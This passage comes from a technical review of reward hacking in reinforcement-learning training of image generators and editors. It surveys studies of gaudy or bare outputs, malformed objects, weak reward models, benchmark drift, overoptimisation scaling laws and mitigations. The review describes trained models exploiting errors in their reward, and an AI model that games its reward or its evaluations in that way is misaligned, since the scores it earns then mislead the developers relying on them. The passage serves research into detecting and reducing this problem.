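| Seed-1.5-VL | 79.3 | 6.74 | 6.44 | 6.03 |
| Edit-R1 7B | 82.2 | 6.86 | 7.20 | 6.24 |

The least accurate reward made the editor worse. Raising accuracy from 69.3% to 72.0% turned the loss into a gain, while raising it from 75.4% to 82.2% added only 0.04. Seed-1.5-VL doesn't fit the pattern. It was more accurate than the 7B model before the human pairs, but the editor it trained scored lower, mainly because visual quality fell from 7.25 to 6.44. The semantic scores follow accuracy much more closely than the visual scores do. A single accuracy figure may therefore miss a weakness in judging visual quality that later affects the trained editor.

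Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal results either, as Su and colleagues' reward models with and without CrossPairs showed. Rewards can also differ in which edits they improve most. *RewardHarness* (2026) compares its own reward with EditReward on the editor FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, using the same Flow-GRPO settings. Its reward raised the overall ImgEdit-Bench score from 3.32 to 3.52. It did better than EditReward at adjusting objects, extracting them and changing backgrounds, but EditReward produced larger gains for adding and replacing objects. The better choice therefore depends partly on which edits users ask for.

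The gain is also limited by the editor being trained. Yang and colleagues' most accurate reward model raised OmniGen2's GEdit-Bench score by 1.00, but it raised UniRef-Image-Edit's score, which started at 7.46, by only 0.12. Edit-R1 raised Qwen-Image-Edit's overall score from 7.45 to 7.50, but its score for changes to a person's pose or movement rose from 4.01 to 4.62. An average can therefore hide a useful improvement in an editor that already does most tasks well.

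For image generation, *Read It Back* compared nine VLMs with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters as rewards. Larger VLMs didn't consistently train a better generator. Qwen3-VL-30B was the best external model, raising BAGEL's GenEval score by 4.3 points, but BAGEL's own image-reading component raised it by 5.5. The paper suggests that a reward works better when it interprets images similarly to the policy. This fits the theory that different policies need different rewards. But the comparison varied the size and type of the VLM, not its measured accuracy, so it doesn't show that a less accurate reward trained a better generator.

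## What happens to the images when a reward is optimised too hard?

The effect of reward hacking on images depends on the reward. Training on a preference model tends to make images gaudy, while training on an object check tends to make them bare. Both can produce people with extra limbs. Hong and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained the same generator with several rewards.

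### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues used Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that generates images token by token, as a language model generates text, rather than by removing noise. They trained a separate copy for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards. HPS is the preference model HPSv2, Grounding DINO is an object detector, and ORM is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

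| Reward | What it scores | Images after training |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | How much people would like the image | Vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, with less accurate objects and positions |
| Grounding DINO | Whether the requested objects are present | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether the image matches the prompt | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
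| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

Several scores that weren't part of the reward were tracked during training. Each reward mainly raised the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for correct objects and fit with the prompt. Training on the detector or ORM had the opposite effect. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently with any of the rewards. The run with HPS alone was the least stable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains.

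All four rewards led to malformed objects. The examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

These examples don't show how common the faults were or whether the images got worse overall, so Hong and colleagues used WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the image should show mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table also includes the larger Janus-Pro-7B, which they trained in the same way.

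| Reward in training | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetic | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

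In the small model, every reward improved all three scores, including realism, despite the malformed objects. In the larger model, HPS made images more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt, which fits the definition of reward hacking much better. This is probably because a weak generator has so much room to improve that even a flawed reward helps, while a stronger one has more to lose. ORM and the combined reward improved all three scores in both models, so a reward can produce malformed objects and still improve the images overall.

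### Why the rewards don't prevent malformed objects

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with a sound and a flawed image for the same prompt, and counted how often each reward model scored the sound image higher. They counted a tie as half right, which Luo and colleagues did not do in their test.

| Reward model | Sound image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy (%) |
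|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the results for HPS and DeQA, a model that rates image quality, are no better than guessing. The Aesthetic Score did worse than guessing, perhaps because many of the flawed images are more colourful or dramatic. Training on it would therefore tend to favour flawed images.

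The detector and ORM had a different weakness, in that they gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, probably because a bent tennis racket is still recognisable as a racket. When their scores did differ, they favoured the better image about three times out of four. Tied scores provide no training signal to steer the policy away from the fault.

### ArtifactReward

The last row of the table is a reward that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. ArtifactReward asks the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and calculates the score from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

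r = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the probability of "no" is 0.6 and that of "yes" is 0.2, the image scores 0.75. The VLM needs no training. Hong and colleagues improved only the question, using about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure tests a question on these images, collects the ones the VLM gets wrong, and uses a language model to identify the causes of the errors and rewrite the question. It then keeps the best versions and repeats. The first version asked only about artifacts that look unrealistic. An optimised version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

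The accuracy of 80% may be a little high, because the paper doesn't describe separate sets of images for tuning the question and testing it. The better evidence comes from adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards and training Janus-Pro-1B again:

| Reward in training | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetic score without it | Aesthetic score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
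| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Realism rose with every reward. The aesthetic score fell only when the reward included HPS, which suggests that ArtifactReward removed some of the exaggerated colour that had raised the score. Prompt consistency hardly changed for HPS (0.296 to 0.300) but rose from 0.29 to 0.32 for the detector.

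The effect was larger in the 7B model trained on HPS, where realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66. The untrained model scored 0.55, so ArtifactReward did more than undo the damage from HPS. Automatic judges produced all these results, and Hong and colleagues didn't have people compare the trained generators. ArtifactReward also scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so it would miss some faults during training.

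### Missing backgrounds and damaged image quality

An object check can produce even barer images in diffusion models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) used GenEval's object check as the only reward. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.98 in 300 iterations. It started so low because the images were sampled without classifier-free guidance. But the training often led to simplified compositions and missing backgrounds, even when the requested objects were correct. This could begin very early in training. With preference models as the reward, the generators instead settled on recurring styles, colours and visual templates.

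A reward for correct text can do more general damage. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, compared four training methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, including their own, RAM. The reward was the accuracy of the text in the image. They then measured image quality on a separate set of prompts, where higher is better for every score:

| Training method | Text reward | DeQA | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
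|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 4.08 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 3.01 | −0.97 | 0.18 |
| AWM | 0.97 | 2.83 | −0.85 | 0.18 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 3.90 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Flow-GRPO raised the text reward to 0.92 with almost no loss of quality. DiffusionNFT and AWM gained another four or five points, but their image quality collapsed. RAM reached the same reward as AWM with much less damage, so the final reward alone doesn't determine how bad the images get. Bergmeister and colleagues still found a trade-off with RAM, since stopping training earlier gave better image quality but less accurate text.

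Hacking can also affect only some prompts. The image generator that Zhao and colleagues trained behaved as expected on long, detailed prompts but learned a trivial solution for short prompts that only named objects, which a test with detailed prompts alone would have missed.

### Attractive images that ignore the prompt

HPSv3 favours attractive images, so a policy can get a higher reward by ignoring parts of the prompt that would make an image less attractive. In an example from Lim and Gandelsman, HPSv3 gave a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28, even though the prompt specified a black-and-white film look.

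Their experiments also show that hacking can happen without any change to the generator. They trained a language model to choose the generator's settings, such as the prompt it receives at each stage of denoising, and left the generator's weights alone, which should limit how far the images can drift from what it normally makes. When HPSv3 was the reward and the language model rewrote the prompts for FLUX.1-dev, the new images beat those made with default settings 67.5% of the time according to HPSv3, counting ties as half. They won only 12.5% of the time according to Gemini 3 Flash, which considered both beauty and fit with the prompt.

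The result depended on what the language model controlled. When it rewrote the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the new images had a win rate of 65.4% with HPSv3 as the judge, but only 37.7% with Gemini. When it wrote only the negative prompt, a list of things the image should avoid, the win rates were 73.8% with HPSv3 and 57.3% with Gemini. Optimising for HPSv3 seems to have done the most harm when the language model could rewrite the user's prompt.

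Kao and colleagues saw a similar effect after training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself on HPSv3 for 500 steps. Given a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score. They suggest that such reward models favour images with people, bright lighting, strong contrast and sharp detail.

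### Loss of variety

A loss of variety is harder to notice because each picture may look fine by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares several.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, using the Aesthetic Score as the reward. Some training methods raise the reward faster than others, so comparing them after the same number of steps would be unfair. Yan and colleagues instead trained the model with each of seven methods until the score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0, then compared the images on 12 other measures.

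One measure of variety was LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. The average was 0.646 before training, 0.601 after training with DDPO and 0.517 with the worst method, TDPO. With the paper's own method, SGPO, it was 0.653. Methods that reach the same reward can therefore differ greatly in how much variety they lose. In the example images, the methods other than SGPO often repeated similar backgrounds and layouts.

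The measures of variety don't always agree. The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises the images confidently and they cover many kinds of object. It fell with all seven methods, from 30.3 to between 26.0 and 29.8, even though LPIPS rose slightly with two of them. LPIPS can rise because of differences in colour or texture even if the generator produces fewer kinds of scene, so one measure isn't enough.

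### What reward hacking looks like in editing

The best-documented symptom in editing, described earlier, is an output almost identical to the input. Zhao et al. and Khanna et al. both found this.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports two other symptoms in virtual try-on, where an editor dresses a person in a garment from another picture. When the reward was a checklist of pass-or-fail questions, the editor blurred the fabric and washed out its texture, probably because a smooth garment has fewer visible pattern errors and so passes each question more easily. When the reward was a single overall score, the editor raised the saturation and contrast, which made the images more striking but could make the garment look different from the one in the reference picture.

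These findings come from looking through the outputs, without counting how often each fault occurred. They also concern one specialised task, so it isn't clear how common over-smoothing is in general editing. The rise in saturation does match the effect HPS had on generated images.

### How developers detect reward hacking

Since the training reward can't reveal reward hacking, developers look at prompts and scores that played no part in training.

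Testing on new prompts shows whether the policy has learned something that works only on its training prompts. Finding errors in the reward model requires a different scorer, because the reward model is likely to make the same mistakes on new prompts. Bergmeister and colleagues used five scorers and a separate prompt set, DrawBench, which exposed the collapse in quality after training on text.

The check is weaker when the scorers resemble the reward. After training on PickScore, all four methods that Bergmeister and colleagues compared also raised ImageReward, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score on DrawBench. ImageReward, for example, rose from 0.82 to between 1.23 and 1.36. The images may really have improved, but these scorers all learned from human preferences or ratings and could all favour attractive pictures or miss malformed objects. Hong and colleagues tested all of the five scorers except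 PickScore on their pairs of sound and flawed images, and only ImageReward did clearly better than guessing.

Benchmarks that test similar skills can disagree too, so a developer who uses only one may miss a decline. TIIF and UniGenBench++ both test how well images follow prompts. After Kao and colleagues trained a generator with HPSv3 as the reward, its score on short prompts rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on TIIF but fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on UniGenBench++. The largest gain on TIIF was in text rendering, from 45.7 to 62.0. On UniGenBench++, the grammar score fell from 62.3 to 53.2 and the style score from 87.6 to 81.2.

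Small changes may also be due to chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, a checkpoint's benchmark score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging over four images per prompt halves these deviations.

The same paper uses a more targeted test for unrequested styles. A separate VLM answers four yes-or-no questions about the style of every image, whatever the prompt asked for. If one question were about sunsets, a growing share of "yes" answers would show that the generator was adding them when prompts didn't request them. This works well for a style the developer already suspects, but it can't detect one that the questions don't cover.

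People can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Ban and colleagues found garbled text among their generator's failures, as well as the drift towards photorealism. But human comparisons are usually small. Kao and colleagues showed 30 people four images for each of 20 prompts: one from the untrained generator and three from generators trained with different rewards. People chose the image from the generator trained with AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 40.7% to 48.9%. That interval is about what you would get from 600 independent choices, but these choices came from only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result also doesn't show whether the generator trained on a preference model had become worse than the untrained one.

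What annotators are asked also matters. If they are asked only which image they prefer, they may have the same bias towards attractive pictures as the voters whose choices were used to train many reward models.

### When benchmarks drift away from human judgment

A benchmark that agreed with people when it came out can become inaccurate as generators change. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*, and they measured it for the original GenEval from 2023. They generated an image for each of its 553 prompts with eight generators, then repeated this with longer, rewritten prompts for the six generators trained to use them. Three people judged each image, which gave 23,226 annotations. Annotators answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether its quality was good.

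The table shows the percentage of images that matched the original prompts, according to GenEval and according to people, for seven of the generators.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
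| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgment for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval also ranked Gemini behind BAGEL and Qwen-Image, although people gave Gemini the highest score. Papers often report GenEval improvements of two or three points, which is much smaller than the error on Gemini.

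GenEval's object detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. So when BAGEL drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench. GenEval's rules for judging positions cause errors too. A suitcase under a table overlaps with the table in the image, so GenEval is likely to mark a correct picture as wrong.

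*EPIC* (2026) found the same problem in its own results. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct. The recheck covered only images marked as wrong, so it doesn't show how many wrong images GenEval had passed.

Drift makes reinforcement learning results harder to interpret, because many developers also train on GenEval's checks. If the detector rejects correct images, a policy can raise its score by drawing the same objects in a way the detector recognises. This may explain some of the rise from 63% to 95% that Liu and colleagues achieved. The 7.4-point gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large suggests that it explains less than half of the rise, but Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Medium version, for which Kamath and colleagues have no figures.

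GenEval also has little room left to measure progress. With rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of images from each of the four newest generators to be correct. GenEval 2 therefore has harder prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". People judged that the best generator got only 35.8% of them completely right.

Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a VLM about each object, attribute, count and relation separately and combines the answers. It scores a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore tends to drift from human judgment on images from generators released after its VLM, while Soft-TIFA stays close. They don't expect any benchmark to be immune to this drift, and recommend checking automatic scores against people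 regularly.

VLM judges are also less reliable on some kinds of question than others. *UniGenBench++* (2025) examined 168 cases in which Gemini and people disagreed, and 53% of them concerned how objects were combined or related. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the full automatic procedure agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions. But on 117 questions that depend on visual evidence from particular parts of the image, a VLM asked directly, without that evidence, agreed with people only 68.4% of the time. Asking a VLM directly is therefore a poor way to check for small faults, such as an extra finger, that reward models also tend to miss.

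## Why does optimisation find the errors in a reward model?

The image with the highest score in a group is usually overrated, even if the reward model has no systematic bias. Suppose the true quality of the images for a prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score is the true quality plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a group of 24, the top score is on average about 2.8 points above the mean. Half of that lead is error, because picking the highest score favours images with positive errors as well as good images.

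Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, then

expected lead in quality = lead in score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the lead is real. Random error of this kind wastes much of the selection but can't reverse it, because a higher score still means a better image on average.

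Optimisation lowers quality when the highest scores go mainly to bad images. Suppose one image in 100 has a fault that makes the reward model score it above every image without the fault. Best-of-4 selection then returns a faulty image 4% of the time. The rate rises to 63% for best-of-100 and 99% for best-of-500. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a policy doesn't have to move far to exploit an error that affects outputs it already produces.

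Training repeats this selection many times, and each round starts from the images that the previous round made more likely. It can therefore reach images that best-of-N would almost never find. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives a formula for the end point when the reward is either 0 or 1 and training includes a KL penalty with weight β. If a share q of the starting model's images earns the reward, the share after perfect optimisation is

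e^(1/β) q / (1 − q + e^(1/β) q)

Suppose that only one in 10,000 of the original model's images earns the reward, and that it does so because of an error in the reward model. With β = 0.1, such images would make up 69% of the trained model's output, yet a batch of 16 from the original model would contain one only 0.16% of the time. Training can't reinforce an image before the policy has produced it, but at 1,152 images per round, the policy would produce one about every nine rounds.

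The same paper has some evidence that training adapts images to automatic judges. It compared images that people had labelled correct. Some came from a generator trained with reinforcement learning, and a VLM had picked each of the others from 16 attempts. Every judge based on an object detector accepted a far larger share of the images from the trained generator than of those the VLM had picked. Training may have taught the generator to draw objects in ways that detectors recognise, as well as to draw the right objects.

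Training also moves the policy towards images unlike those the reward model learned from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that superficial features dominate the score on such images. They propose this as an explanation and don't measure it, but reward models do get worse on unfamiliar images, as HPSv2 did on images from newer generators.

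### How far a policy can go before it gets worse

Gao and colleagues measured the whole course of this process in language models. They needed the true reward for far more answers than people could rate, so a large reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a language model trained on the smaller models' scores. The true reward rose at first and later fell, following the curve

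true reward = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, log is the natural logarithm, and the starting policy has a true reward of 0. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

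| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The policy performs best at d = 4.48. By d = 12.2 it has lost all of its gain, and beyond that it is worse than before training. For any values of the constants, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks.

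Random error alone can't explain the fall, because under the rule above, quality would keep rising with the score. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, which makes the peak higher and later. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Best-of-N follows a different curve, d(α − βd), with its own constants. Its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 10 for 60,000. Reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so these small values make best-of-N look safer than it is. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

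They found no equally simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Moving further from the starting policy helps until the distance K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support a further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6. More data raises this limit very slowly. Doubling the largest gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

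Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with language models, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and log M explained 99.0%, so that result hardly distinguishes the two. The square root fitted better for the larger reward models. The researchers used best-of-N and a reweighting of existing answers, but did not train a policy or collect human judgements. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise to similar outputs, so they may learn more from each comparison.

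Nobody appears to have published such a fitted curve for image models. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) comes closest, plotting the proxy reward during Flow-GRPO training against separate scores that represent true quality. The proxy rose quickly while the other scores fell sharply. When the reward was for correct text, text covered more and more of the picture until little else was left. This matches the later part of the law, where true quality falls, but the plots don't give constants for predicting the peak for another generator.

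One obstacle is measuring d. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the KL divergence between two versions of a diffusion model has no exact formula. Researchers can calculate an upper bound by adding up the divergence at each denoising step, but a curve fitted to the bound might look different from one fitted to the true value.

### When tiny differences in score count as large ones

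Group-based training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a gap of 0.01 between scores can count as much as a gap of 1. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking.

If such tiny gaps were random, their effects would largely cancel over many groups, but the effects of a consistent bias add up. If slightly darker images always score 0.01 higher, every group of otherwise equal images pushes the policy towards darkness at full strength. Wang and colleagues saw such a drift when they trained FLUX.1-dev with UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160, earlier than with UnifiedReward. HPSv2's scores were also closer together within groups. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two reward models differ in many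 other ways.

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with win rates. A VLM compares every pair of images in a group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

win rate = number of wins / (group size − 1)

In a group of four images with a clear order, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, so small errors matter less. But their method still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so the four images always get advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. Training can therefore treat a trivial difference as a large one, even with win rates.

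Win rates limit the effect of a single extreme score. In the earlier example of 12 edits, the worst one received a 25 by mistake, which put all 11 better edits below the average. If the same scores were converted to win rates, the worst edit would still rank first, but five of the better ones would also be above the average.

Wang and colleagues used an experiment with FLUX.1-dev to separate the effect of win rates from the effect of the VLM that compares the images. In one version, they kept UnifiedReward and converted its scores into win rates. Pref-GRPO uses UnifiedReward's successor, which reasons before it compares two images. UniGenBench is the paper's own test of how well images follow their prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

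| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting scores to win rates accounts for only 0.70 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.84-point lead on UniGenBench. The rest came with the different reward model. Wang and colleagues still call the win rates the key stabilising factor, because the conversion alone clearly reduced the drift towards dark images. Win rates may slow the drift while a better reward model provides most of the improvement in following prompts.

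Pref-GRPO also tolerated some wrong comparisons. Reversing a random 10% of them lowered its UniGenBench score to 67.92, still well above the versions trained on reward scores. The extra comparisons raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of 8, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

Leaving out the division tests the illusory advantage more directly. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows mathematically that the division can greatly inflate advantages in image training, and suggests skipping prompts whose images all get similar rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that leaving out the division also made language models' answers more varied when the reward was noisy, but made little difference when it was noise-free.

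Leaving out the division can also harm training. *GDPO* (2026) trained small language models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of the outputs had the right format with the division and none did without it. The division necessarily enlarges small differences, but how much of the reward hacking in image models this causes is still an open question.

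### Following the reward model's gradient

The methods described so far use the reward model only to score finished images. ReFL and DRaFT, two methods from 2023, also use its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. They pass the gradient back through the last denoising steps to adjust the generator's weights. This gives much more detailed guidance than a single number per image, but the change that raises the score fastest may be meaningless to people.

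Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a change too small to see makes the classifier give a different answer. They suggest that the risk is greatest where the reward is sharp, meaning that a small change to the image has a large effect on its score. They measure sharpness as

sharpness = r(x) − lowest r(x + ε) for any small change ε

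averaged over many images x. Testing every possible change would take too long, so they move the image a small, fixed distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

The remedy is to train on the lowest score in an image's neighbourhood instead of the image's own score. Suppose image A scores 8 but a tiny change could reduce this to 5, while image B scores 7 and no tiny change takes it below 6.8. Ordinary training pushes the generator towards A. Training on the lowest score pushes it towards B, because B's score barely depends on details that people can't see. The full method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before it calculates each update. Neither step changes the reward model.

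To test whether sharpness is associated with reward hacking, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using DRaFT with HPSv2 as the reward. As sharpness rose, PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Both figures come from a single run, and any two quantities that change steadily during training would correlate. The test also uses PickScore and ImageReward in place of human ratings, although both have biases of their own.

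The effect of flattening is stronger evidence, but it varies between methods. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from HPSv2's test set. AlignProp is another method that uses the reward model's gradient.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
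| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

With AlignProp, PickScore fell without flattening and rose with it. But flattening also raised HPSv2.1, the kind of score that training was meant to increase, by 7 points. If flattening had only stopped the generator from exploiting errors, that score should have risen less, so flattening seems to have made the optimisation work better in general. ReFL improved all three scores even without flattening, so following the gradient doesn't always lead to hacking, at least by these measures. In a study with 17 people, the images from flattened training did better, but Kim and Sim consider it too small for firm conclusions.

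Some over-optimisation does not come from errors in the reward. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) studied reward guidance, which uses the reward's gradient to steer each image as the generator makes it, without changing the generator's weights. They solved a simple case exactly, in which the outputs follow a bell curve and the reward rises as an output gets closer to a target point. The ideal result balances staying close to the original outputs against getting a high reward. At one setting, it moves the average two thirds of the way to the target and keeps a third of the variance. The simplest form of the approximation that most practical methods use moves the average 108% of the way, past the target, and keeps only 14% of the variance.

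The reward in this example is perfectly accurate, so the overshoot and the loss of variety come entirely from the approximation. Using more samples in the approximation helps only slowly. The proof covers guidance, not training, but it shows that a better reward model wouldn't prevent every case of over-optimisation.

### Prompts with different ceilings

A good picture of a grey pebble on grey sand may never score as high as a good picture of a peacock at sunset. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores and the highest score both varied between prompts. The paper argues that training towards one common target then causes reward hacking, because for some prompts only a bad image that exploits the reward model could reach the target.

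The measurements support the first part of this argument, that prompts have different ceilings. The second part rests on assumptions, and there is a problem with the formula. The loss that the paper criticises is

loss = C − r(x)

where C is the common target. Because C is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, and setting it to 10 or to 1,000 gives exactly the same updates. Training raises the reward for every prompt as far as it can, with or without a target. What it lacks is a reason to stop once the images for a prompt are as good as they can honestly be.

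The paper also tested targets set separately for each prompt, based on the best of 50 images from the original generator. On their own, these made little difference. With a weighted sum of four rewards, 13.7% of images beat the original generator's on all four scores and 3.5% did worse on all four, compared with 13.4% and 2.6% for the best version with a common target. The full method did better, with 17.1% and 2.4%, but it also removes reward models when a VLM detects that they are damaging the images, and it matches each image's scores to those of better images for the same prompt. Its success is therefore weak evidence that ceilings cause hacking. The best of 50 images is also a low estimate of the ceiling, because a generator that really improves should be able to exceed it.

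Ceilings could still matter in Flow-GRPO, which has no common target. As the images for a simple prompt approach the best possible, the real differences between them shrink, and errors account for more of the differences in their scores. Dividing by the standard deviation still keeps the updates at full strength. If this happens, human ratings should stop rising earlier for prompts with low ceilings, while the reward keeps climbing. Researchers could check this by having people rate images for the same prompts throughout a training run.

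## Which measures reduce reward hacking, and how well do they work?

Developers can limit how far the policy moves from its starting model or make the reward harder to exploit, and many do both. The usual limit is a KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from the starting model. An exploit then improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than it increases the penalty.

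### The KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty, and measured quality on a separate set of prompts. The untrained model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward on those prompts.

| Reward in training | KL penalty | Final reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
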